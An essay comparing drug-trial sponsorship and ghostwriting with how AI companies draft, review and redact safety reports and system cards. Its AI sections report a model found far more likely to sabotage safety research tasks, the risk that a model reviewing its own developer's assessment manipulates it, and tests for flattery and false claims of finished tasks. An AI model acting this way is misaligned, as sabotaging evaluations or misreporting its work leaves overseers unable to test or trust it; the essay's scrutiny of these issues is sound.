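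A better approach is to compare trials that addressed the same question. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that had done this, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, it found no detectable difference in estimated benefit between company-funded trials and similar trials without company funding. The ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), where a figure below 1 means that company-funded trials exaggerated the effect.

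Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned in advance to separate studies of commercial money alone from studies of the risk that the funder influenced the trial. For money alone the ratio was 1.06, with no sign of exaggeration. Where the funder was likely to have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting, the ratio was 0.88, so trials overstated the effect by 12% on average. The researchers want to see this confirmed, and a difference between subgroups is weaker evidence than an overall result. But the difference fits the view that exaggeration comes more from the funder's control than from its money.

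The same four researchers worked with many others on COMFIT, a larger database of 4,936 trials. Using about a fifth of the data, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. That would mean commercial funding in general exaggerates intervention effects by a modest but real amount.

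These figures suggest a much smaller effect than Cochrane's, but they measure something narrower. Comparing only trials of similar questions removes most of any advantage a sponsor gains by choosing an easy question. A comparison of published trials also misses the results of unpublished ones. Some specialties show no effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no link between industry involvement and effect size in cardiovascular trials, although companies had funded 88% of them, leaving few others for comparison. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which covers 178 hand surgery trials, also reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

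The most convincing test of whether funding affects results is *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), which compares psychiatric trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

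Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the other treatments was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its manufacturer was involved, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35. The gap was wider when comparing trials sponsored by different companies. Oostrom found that companies do test better drugs and choose weaker comparators, as sceptics had argued, but the effect remained after holding both constant. It fell to 0.14 after accounting for how long the drug had been on the market.

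Oostrom then looked for what caused the effect. Differences in doses, trial length and types of patient explained about 4% of it, which is evidence against the suspicion that dosing was the main cause. But that estimate is very uncertain, and antipsychotics, the drugs Heres and colleagues had studied, made up only a quarter of the data. Non-publication explained far more. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, whereas for other trials the result made little difference. Adding back the missing trials would remove between 50% and 90% of the effect. Those figures are rough because Oostrom had results for only 77 unpublished trials and had to assume that the rest resembled them.

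For psychiatric drugs, there is strong evidence that sponsorship itself inflated the published results, and analyses using two quite different methods both attribute a large share of the inflation to non-publication. It would be rash to apply the same percentages to surgery or heart disease.

### Ghostwriting or sponsorship?

None of these figures measures the effect of ghostwriting. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker funded the trial, or if an author worked for the company or declared a tie to it. A company-funded trial that academics analysed and wrote up therefore falls into the same group as one whose paper an agency drafted entirely. The Cochrane comparison also groups studies by sponsor.

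To isolate the effect of ghostwriting, researchers would need two sets of company trials that differed only in whether a ghostwriter was involved. The ghostwritten set is hard to assemble because successful ghostwriting leaves no trace in the paper. In *A portrait of commissioned literature*, Bernisson (2026) built a database of almost 30,000 papers involving medical writing agencies and similar companies. For 4,784 of them, the evidence came from the agencies' own websites or from documents released in lawsuits rather than from the papers themselves. Only 18% of those papers acknowledged an agency, and about a third listed one among the authors' affiliations. Researchers relying on the text of the papers would have wrongly classified the rest as written without an agency.

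The second set is also hard to find. In the Danish study, 33 of the 44 company-initiated trials had ghost authors. That leaves 11 for comparison, and some of those may have had ghost authors whom the protocols did not reveal.

Even with perfect records, the two sets would probably differ in other ways. Companies hire agencies for the papers that matter to their sales, and they usually control the data for those papers too. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* notes that the 55 published papers on one agency's list for Pfizer's antidepressant sertraline consistently stressed the drug's good points and under-reported its side effects. But Sismondo, in *Ghost Management*, points out that the agency was also tracking submission dates, revisions and journals' requests, and that Pfizer had contributed to the research as well as the writing. Readers can't tell from the papers how much of the slant came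 from the person who drafted them.

Studies of open company involvement come a little closer to an answer. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 91% of trials with a company employee among the authors and 79% of those without. The figure was 93% when only company analysts had handled the data and 87% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Companies may well keep more control over trials they expect to succeed, so even the first difference does not prove that their employees changed the results. Both comparisons also cover only involvement by people whose names or employers readers could see.

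Outside researchers who write their own papers may still favour a company because of their financial ties. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* covered 195 drug trials, and 58% of the lead investigators had such ties. Applied Clinical Trials reports that trials led by investigators with ties had higher odds of a favourable result (odds ratio 3.37), even after the researchers adjusted for who funded the trial.

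A cleaner experiment would be to give the same protocol and finished tables to a company's writer and an independent one, then ask readers who don't know which is which to compare the two papers. That would measure the effect of wording alone. I can't usefully guess the result, but the figures above set some limits. At least in psychiatry, the largest measured cause of inflated results is trials that nobody wrote up, which can happen without a ghostwriter.

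### The same routes in a developer's tests

An AI developer can use all four routes, though often to produce the opposite kind of result. A drug company usually wants its trial to find an effect, whereas a developer testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would rather find none. A weak drug trial tends to hurt its sponsor because it may miss a real benefit, but a weak safety evaluation may miss a real danger and so make the model look safer. The closest medical parallels are therefore non-inferiority trials and the search for side effects, where the company hopes to find no difference.

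Of the ways sponsors shaped drug trial results, the choice of question applies most directly to AI safety reports. A developer decides which dangers to test for and how hard to push the model, including how many attempts it gets, which tools it may use, and whether its safeguards are switched on. Too little effort can make a model look safer than it is, much as giving a rival drug at too low a dose can make the sponsor's drug look better. The choice of baseline matters in the same way as the choice of comparator in a drug trial. A new model may look alarming compared with a novice working without AI, but unremarkable compared with the developer's previous model.

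Like drug sponsors, AI developers can choose how to analyze their results. If a model completes a dangerous task in two attempts out of ten, the developer can report that it is capable of the task or that it fails 80% of the time. If the developer chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results, that choice could determine whether the model crosses a threshold based on the score.

The staff who draft a system card control its wording, as Tom did. Before Anthropic could report no "new concerning" properties in Opus 5, someone had to decide what counted as new and as concerning. Readers can at least compare that claim with the results later in the card.

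Readers of a system card can't check for results that the developer left out. A developer could change a test after disliking the result and publish only the second version, or drop an unfavorable evaluation from the card without mentioning it. Turner and colleagues could compare the 94% positive rate in published antidepressant trials with the 51% rate in the FDA's analysis because the FDA had a list of all 74 trials. California requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but not a list of every test they ran, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the tests had reassuring results.

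## Who writes and approves AI companies' safety reports

The people who know which tests a developer left out of a safety report work for the developer, and some of them help write the report. California's law does not require the company to name them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic each decide what to disclose beyond the legal minimum.

Anthropic has published the steps its risk reports go through, in enough detail to follow a report from testing to publication. This procedure doesn't show how the other four companies work.

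### From a test result to a published report

Suppose Maya works at Anthropic and tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The steps in this example come from the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

The policy requires each risk report to describe the tests and their results, but it lets the company choose the tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It also decides how thoroughly to test each model. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) explains that it used only automated tests to check Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, for biological and chemical risks. It left out the tests with human experts and participants because Haiku was not among its most advanced models. It assessed the mid-sized Claude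 Sonnet 5.5 partly on the basis that the more capable Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds. Both decisions were sensible ways to reduce testing, and Anthropic disclosed them.

In-house experts then assess the risks and draft the report. If Maya is one of them, she has more say over the text than Ruth, the drug company's statistician, had over hers. Colleagues comment on the draft, and under the policy they should look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company will also "usually" consult outsiders it trusts.

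The draft and the comments go for approval to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. A drug company's executives also approve their company's reports, but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale.

After approving the report, the two executives send it, their decisions and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. So if Maya objected in writing, the directors should see her objection, but only after the report has been approved. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add little danger because its rivals' models are already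 dangerous. Any company in a race can easily make that argument, so requiring the extra approval seems sensible.

Lawyers and communications staff do not appear in the procedure. Lawyers presumably advise on redactions, since legal obligations are one of the grounds for making them. Readers can't tell from the policy whether communications staff edit the draft, or whether Maya sees the text again after others have changed it.

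Anthropic's policy lets it redact a report to obey the law or to protect its intellectual property, the public or someone's privacy, and leaves room for other reasons. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". Sometimes readers learn almost nothing about what was removed, as when Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix in the February 2026 report's contents list with "Appendix redacted".

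To check the redactions, the policy relies mainly on employees who receive the full text to speak up if the public version leaves out something important. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but they work only if an employee notices a problem and decides to raise it.

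The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and also has redactions serious enough to stop readers from judging its conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

These steps apply to risk reports. The policy contains no similar procedure for drafting system cards, which appear far more often.

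Anthropic's risk reports also no longer have bylines. Its pilot report, published in October 2025, named four authors and two internal reviewers, so readers knew which four people to ask about a particular argument. The title pages of the February and August 2026 reports give only the company's web address. The change may be innocent, since the later reports cover more kinds of risk and probably had many more contributors, though ICMJE asks for names even when a large trial has many contributors.

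### The August 2026 report and its correction of February's

The report Anthropic published on 14 August is the fullest example of this procedure in use. It covers the company's models up to 15 July and runs to 186 pages, compared with just over 100 for February's report.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its August report changes that rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological weapons were not running on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

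This correction was quick by medicine's standards. The journal that published the 2000 review of Roundup took eight years to retract it after the Heydens email became public, whereas Anthropic revised its rating in about six months and explained why. However, only Anthropic could have found this mistake. A reviewer with the whole February text could have questioned its reasoning, but could not have known about a gap that the drafters had missed. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made other undiscovered problems more likely.

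Safety reports can also record smaller corrections. The first page of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists changes that the company made three days after publication. One change narrowed a claim about testing. The original wording had implied that staff attacked a whole safety system to look for flaws, when they had attacked only one key component. Somebody evidently checked the text against what staff had done, though only after publication.

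Anthropic's August report raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low". The company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The blogger thezvi disagreed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noting that the last of the section's eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total risk can't reasonably be lower. A possible answer is that the section covers only misalignment that nobody caused on purpose, and that "very low" referred only to this. A journal reviewer would probably have made the company state which risk it meant.

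He also pointed out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and he leaned towards "medium" himself. Without strict definitions, the people who approve a report have a lot of freedom in choosing between these terms, and readers can't tell how much worse the evidence would have to get before they chose another one.

The trust did not ask for an outside review of the August report, but Anthropic arranged some outside scrutiny of both reports. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and published an original and an updated version of its review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms of their review let Anthropic veto or redact their text, but Anthropic did neither.

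### Claude's review of the draft

Anthropic also had a model review the misalignment section, and included the roughly two-page review after the section's overall assessment. An instance of Mythos 5, one of the two models the section focuses on, did the review in 24 minutes. Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the codebase, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew.

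Its text began with a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the section candid and largely faithful to the record, and then made three criticisms, which The Next Web summarised:

- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data. That mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into training.
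- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that was, in the review's judgement, among the most informative about the models' alignment. The company could have published an abstract version, and "the public record is poorer for its absence".

The review also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Listing a company as the author tends to hide this kind of information.

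Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report without that added detail and with the incident still redacted.

Anthropic was short of time partly because of its own policy, which allows at most 30 days between the date up to which a report covers its models and the date of publication. This report's coverage ended on 15 July, and it was published on 14 August, exactly 30 days later. To spend longer on Claude's criticisms, Anthropic would have had to break the rule or move the coverage date and assess whatever had happened since.

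In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, Anthropic put completeness ahead of speed. It finished the main draft on 20 August, sent it for review, and revised it in response before publishing in October (Anthropic, 2025). It also let METR and an internal team see all the redacted passages and comment on whether each redaction was appropriate. But the published report described the risks as they had stood in the summer, and it dealt mostly with a model that was no longer the company's newest. A journal editor normally settles this trade-off by holding a paper until its authors have answered the reviewers, but nobody had that power over the August report.

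The 24 minutes the review took are weak evidence of how much weight it deserves, because a model can read far more than a person in that time. The model's access to the company's records matters more. Peer reviewers in medicine seldom see the patient data, but this reviewer could search messages between staff about the events in the report. Two of its criticisms depended on such records, and an outsider with only the public text could hardly have made them.

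The praise is weaker evidence than the criticism, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what it could see and wrote its instructions. The section is also about whether models like Mythos 5 might act against their developer's intentions, and a model that did might well call the report candid. In its own policy for more advanced systems, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the analysis behind risk assessments, because the models might manipulate the results.

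The criticisms are more believable because they went against the company's interest, but a few mild criticisms can also make a favourable verdict look independent. The public can't judge whether the review was right about the redacted incident, though an employee or outside reviewer who has seen it can.

The academics in Wyeth's files could refuse to sign, as Sandra Leiblum did until DesignWrite made the changes she wanted. A model reviewing its developer's report has no signature to withhold. Anthropic could publish the model's three criticisms without changing the text, and it agreed that the text could have been better on two of them. Publishing them was still more open than keeping the review private. Comments on a draft in the drug companies' files became public because a court released them.

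### Tests that AI models grade

AI models routinely grade the tests behind a safety report, though a model reviewing the report itself is unusual enough to make the news. Anthropic describes this grading openly. One test of political even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model scores the answers. For a test of honesty, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5 and had an AI model check each one for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, from flattery to claiming to have finished a task that it hadn't, which makes more than 32,000 judgements. In a test of election misinformation, a model also plays the user who tries to talk Claude into breaking the rules.

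People could not make that many judgements before a release, and they grade inconsistently when tired. But a grader from the same family as the model may miss the same things the model does. If Claude models tend to miss a certain kind of flattery, the score for flattery will look better than it should, and more testing with the same grader will not reveal the error. Anthropic notes that its scores for misleading behaviour are most useful for comparing models with one another. A comparison is more reliable than an absolute score if the grader makes the same mistakes with every model.

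A developer can check a grader by having people score a random sample of the same answers and publishing how often their scores match the grader's. Outsiders can do some of this checking when the test is public. The even-handedness test, for example, is open source, so anyone can rerun it with another company's model as the grader.

The August report shows how much can depend on a model's reading. To find out whether anyone had misused the contractor platforms, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message in around 133 million exchanges from the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people were deliberately trying to provoke bad answers, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful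 of conversations contained information that might have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

People read 92 transcripts, and a model read the rest. Reading the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged can reveal its false alarms, but not the cases it missed. Anthropic's conclusion that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk therefore depends partly on how well one of its own models sorted the transcripts. Anthropic also cited the fact that most of the conversations were short. People could not practically have read all 133 million exchanges, but staff could have read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

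It is harder to establish how much of the reports themselves a model drafts. Anthropic's policy assigns the drafting to its subject matter experts and does not specify whether they may use a model to write. Readers can't easily tell from a finished system card whether a person or Claude wrote the first draft, just as they couldn't easily tell who had drafted a ghostwritten paper. A developer could easily adapt medicine's rule for acknowledged writers by adding a line about which sections a model drafted and who checked them.

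The same question arises for the critics. Thezvi mentions that Claude Opus corrected one of his judgements while he was editing his commentary on the August report. The correction made him harsher on Anthropic, so this case shows no sign of bias. But if most outside readers use the developers' models to read reports this long, their reviews will be less independent than they look.

### Whether outsiders can reproduce the results

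A reader who doesn't know who wrote a result can still trust it if somebody else has repeated the test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* looked at whether others can repeat the tests. Its researchers, from a centre for AI security at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models.

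They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest results on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Some of those results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods. Others require settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers, or very large computing budgets.

The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model was trained on a test's questions or answers, so its score may be too high. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier cards included. It had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This makes results even harder to reproduce,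 because an outsider who gets a lower score may not know whether the published figure was wrong or the safeguard lowered the score.

These findings mostly concern capability scores, which a company wants to be high. Simula also criticised how the card presents bad news about safety. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic included this finding in the card, but the researchers thought it gave the finding little prominence, placing it beneath a reassuring headline. They considered this the clearest case of the company presenting the model as better than the evidence shows, and found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

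Two of the antidepressant papers likewise moved an unfavourable main result to a less prominent place. Most of the recast papers left theirs out, whereas Anthropic published the finding. Anthropic also named in the card the government institute that produced it, so readers could tell which evidence came from outside the company. Labelled outside results are probably the easiest part of a system card to trust, provided that the outside body would object publicly if the developer summarised its results unfairly.

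### Will system cards get worse?

The quality of these documents may fall as models become more dangerous. While models pose little danger, an honest report does a developer little harm. If a model became seriously dangerous, an honest report might lead a government to stop the company's work, or lead customers and staff to leave. The pressure to word things favourably would therefore be greatest when readers most needed the truth. Reports could become misleading without anyone lying, because employees who want to believe that their model is safe can sincerely accept a weak argument for it.

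Secrecy and speed would make the problem worse. As competition grows, developers will keep more of their methods secret, so more of a report's argument will rest on evidence that readers can't see. Faster development also leaves less time to test the final version of a model, and less time for outsiders to read the report before a new model replaces the one it describes. Something similar to this limited testing already happens when Anthropic reviews whether its own staff may use a new model. Thezvi notes that for Model 2, the unreleased model in the August report, this review was much shorter than a full one and consisted mostly of discussions among the people most involved. Most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from earlier versions of the model.

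Staff will not rely on models to draft safety reports while the models write poor ones, and relying on them will do no harm if they come to write excellent ones. The danger is in the period between, when a draft reads well enough to satisfy a busy employee but contains mistakes that the employee would have avoided by writing it. The quality of reports could therefore fall for a while before it improves.

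But AI can also make the reports better. It can repeat experiments, try variations and read every transcript where people would have read only a sample. The reports should also matter more as the stakes rise, which gives companies reason to put more work into them and outsiders reason to examine them more closely.

The record so far is mixed, and most of it concerns one company. Anthropic has made its risk reports longer and has disclosed embarrassing failures in them. Thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but decided he had been wrong, because the company was disclosing a good deal that it didn't have to. But the bylines are gone, the cards no longer include some details about contamination, and in August the company ran out of time to deal with criticisms that it accepted. The extra length is not obviously a good sign. Thezvi found the August report hard to get through and apologised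 in advance for misreadings. He also noted that Anthropic described the failures it listed as only a "representative sample", so readers have to trust the company's judgement of what is representative.

The incentives look like the strongest reason to expect decline, because they resemble those that led Wyeth's marketing staff to want the metabolic results left out of a paper. The prediction about AI drafting is much more speculative, because outsiders don't know how much of the text is now written by models and so would not notice a change. The simplest way to settle the matter is to keep comparing each new card with the ones before it, as Simula's researchers did, and to record what has disappeared.

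Critics could also accidentally discourage companies from publishing. According to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If a company gets bad headlines for a flawed report while a silent competitor gets none, both will learn to publish less. A critic who finds an admitted failure in one company's report can reduce that risk by asking the other companies, by name, whether they have had the same failure.

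## Disclosing money, roles and writing help

Medicine has usually responded to hidden company influence by requiring people to declare it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and that some consist only of disclosure. Disclosure is attractive partly because nobody has to give up money or control. An AI developer could just as easily add declarations to its system cards. Their value would depend on whether anyone can check them and whether readers use them.

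### What authors, writers and companies have to declare

By 2019, more than 5,400 medical journals required authors to fill in ICMJE's conflict-of-interest form. Its two main questions appear in John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*. In the first, authors had to say whether they or their institutions had received money or help for the work, including help with the writing. In the second, they had to say whether any financial relationships over the past 36 months, such as consulting, shares or lecture fees, could seem to have influenced the text. Professor Lind, the guest author of the invented blood pressure paper, would have had to answer yes to the first question, because the company paid Tom to write the paper.

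Authors answer these questions themselves, and journals have no routine access to company payment records to check the answers against. Leaving something out is a breach of academic ethics, but the author faces no penalty if nobody notices. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* looked at 283 authors of studies on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. Of the 116 who had received relevant payments, 89 declared all of them, 12 declared some and 15 declared none, so nearly a quarter left out at least some payments.

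Journals also rely on authors to name anyone who helped with the writing and disclose who paid for that help. According to Langdon-Neuner, the European Medical Writers Association suggests thanking a named person "who provided medical writing services on behalf of" a named company. A review in *Neuropsychopharmacology* instead thanked Sally Laden for "editorial support in developing early drafts" and separately mentioned an unrestricted grant from a company called Cyberonics. It didn't explain that Cyberonics had paid her, and *Science* criticised the omission.

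Some authors leave writers out because they don't know the rules. At one university faculty, 50 of 66 researchers had not heard of ICMJE's authorship criteria. Others fear that a journal will reject a paper if its editors know a company's writer worked on it. Langdon-Neuner thinks that fear is justified, but that rejection is more likely if the editor discovers a hidden writer. Editors can look for one in a Word file's properties, though somebody may have changed them. A writer who would rather not be named could also refuse permission, which ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) still require authors to get from the people they thank.

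The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires the company that pays to disclose the payment. Congress passed it as part of the Affordable Care Act after studies found that voluntary disclosure was inadequate, according to *Analysis of payments to GI physicians in the United States*. Every year, makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies must report certain payments they make to physicians and teaching hospitals. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* notes that the reports go on a public, searchable website. The Act sets fines for companies that fail to report payments, and higher fines for those that do so knowingly.

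This gives outsiders a second record to compare with authors' declarations. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) made such a comparison before the federal website opened, using payment data from seven companies that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled. However, the Act misses some ghostwriting payments. It would cover a lecture fee that Wyeth paid to a professor of medicine, but not the $25,000 that Wyeth paid DesignWrite for a paper.

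The newest rules concern AI, and in January 2026 ICMJE added a section on its use in publishing. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the Philippine ear, nose and throat journal PJOHNS, requires authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. If a chatbot did some of the analysis, they must also give the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool's version. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that *JAMA* now requires a specific disclosure in the acknowledgements, and that authors should not use AI to generate references, opinion pieces or letters. The 2003 guidelines for drug companies had a similar rule about medical writers and opinion pieces.

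Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors declared using AI when they submitted a manuscript. At the *JAMA* journals, 68% of the declared uses were for correcting or polishing language. The true rate of AI use is probably much higher, but there is no outside record to check authors' answers against. Authors who don't declare it are therefore unlikely to face consequences unless the AI has left an obvious trace, such as an invented reference.

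### Whether disclosure changes readers' judgement

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American specialists in internal medicine each read three summaries of trials of invented drugs. One summary named a large drug company as the funder, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, and one mentioned no funding. The three trials each doctor read about also differed in rigor, with one strong, one middling and one weak.

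The doctors recognised the weak trials. MDedge reports that they said they were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug tested in a weak trial than one tested in a middling trial. They also said they were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug from a company-funded trial than one from a trial with no stated funding, and half as inclined to prescribe it as one from an NIH-funded trial. Disclosing company funding therefore reduced their willingness to prescribe about as much as real flaws in the method did, and the reduction was similar for strong and weak trials.

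Jeffrey Drazen, the editor-in-chief of NEJM, thought doctors should judge a trial by the quality of its full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's blog, defended doctors who were sceptical of company trials. It argued that even an eight-page article can't show every decision behind a trial, so a company can distort the results without making the trial look less rigorous. That is a fair defence, given how the antidepressant trials reached the journals. But no one knows how much doctors should discount company trials, and discounting them all equally gives companies little reason to run better ones.

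The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers expected. Other experiments found less of an effect from disclosure. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of an invented antipsychotic about equally credible whether or not they knew that a company had paid for it, although they were critical of the industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing this information had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

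John and colleagues tested disclosure on reviewers of real papers. Between June 2014 and January 2018, software at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent the authors' declarations to some of a paper's reviewers and withheld them from others, so the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper. The trial involved 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw the declarations gave papers an average score of 2.74, and those who didn't gave 2.70 (difference 0.04, 95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.14).

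Papers with declared conflicts did no worse when reviewers saw the conflicts, scoring 2.96 compared with 2.85 when reviewers did not. The journal's editors had earlier said that a typical decision would change only with a difference of about 0.4 points, and the trial was large enough to rule out a fall of that size. Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with conflicts had commercial funding, but their scores also barely differed.

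In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had been sent the disclosures remembered seeing them, and reviewers generally believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. But nobody had told them whether to check the methods more carefully, ask for another expert or recommend rejection. John and colleagues point out that disclosure may still help editors and watchdog groups, or discourage researchers from taking the money. It has helped researchers who study sponsorship, such as Oostrom.

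Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of coins in jars. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Each of the 147 students was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer their guess was to the true value.

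Some advisers also earned more when their estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In half of these latter sessions, the estimator saw a note about this incentive in large, bold type under the suggestion.

| How the adviser earned money | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 |
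| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed a jar was worth, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested over $7 more. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them with less money and their advisers with more.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. In a later experiment, more advisers exaggerated than held back. Those who held back thought a suspicious estimator would ignore an extreme suggestion.

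Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two lotteries. Among people who received the bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser kept this interest secret, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was dishonest. They felt less pressure to follow the advice when an outside source disclosed the conflict privately, or when they could choose in private or after a pause.

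These figures probably don't apply directly to safety reports. The reader of a system card isn't face to face with its author, and Anthropic's staff have more at stake than students in a coin-jar experiment. Moral licensing could still matter. After disclosing that their tests may understate what a model can do, the people drafting a card may feel freer to put a reassuring sentence at the top. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

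Disclosure works better under some conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to biased advice if they received unbiased advice at the same time, both were honestly labelled, and the biased advice was clearly biased. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments with such favourable results tend to make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In medicine the bias is usually subtler. The lesson for system cards is to print an outside body's result next to the developer's own claim.

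### What a system card could usefully declare

Readers can tell from the cover of an Anthropic system card that Anthropic paid for the tests, so a line saying so would add nothing. They don't know how the company's staff turned the test results into the published text.

The card could start by stating who ran each test. If Maya's team at Anthropic wrote, ran and scored the biology test, readers should know that no contractor or government institute did any of that work. Labelling only the outside tests leaves readers to guess about the rest, particularly when a developer ran a test that someone else designed.

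Each section could also end with a short statement about how it was written, for example that the biology team drafted it, that legal and communications staff could change it, and that the people who ran the tests had read the final version and agreed with it. The testers' agreement would probably be the most informative part, because a developer that could not truthfully report it would have to leave it out or explain why, and readers would learn something either way. Job titles could replace names where naming staff might expose them to harassment.

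AI developers could adopt PJOHNS's rule almost unchanged for text or analysis that came from a model. They would give the model's version, the date and the prompt, and name the person who checked the output. The disclosure should also give readers something they can act on, which the declarations in John and colleagues' trial did not. Readers can do little with the warning "A model graded these answers." If the developer added that people had regraded 200 of the answers and disagreed with the model on 30, readers could judge how far to trust the score.

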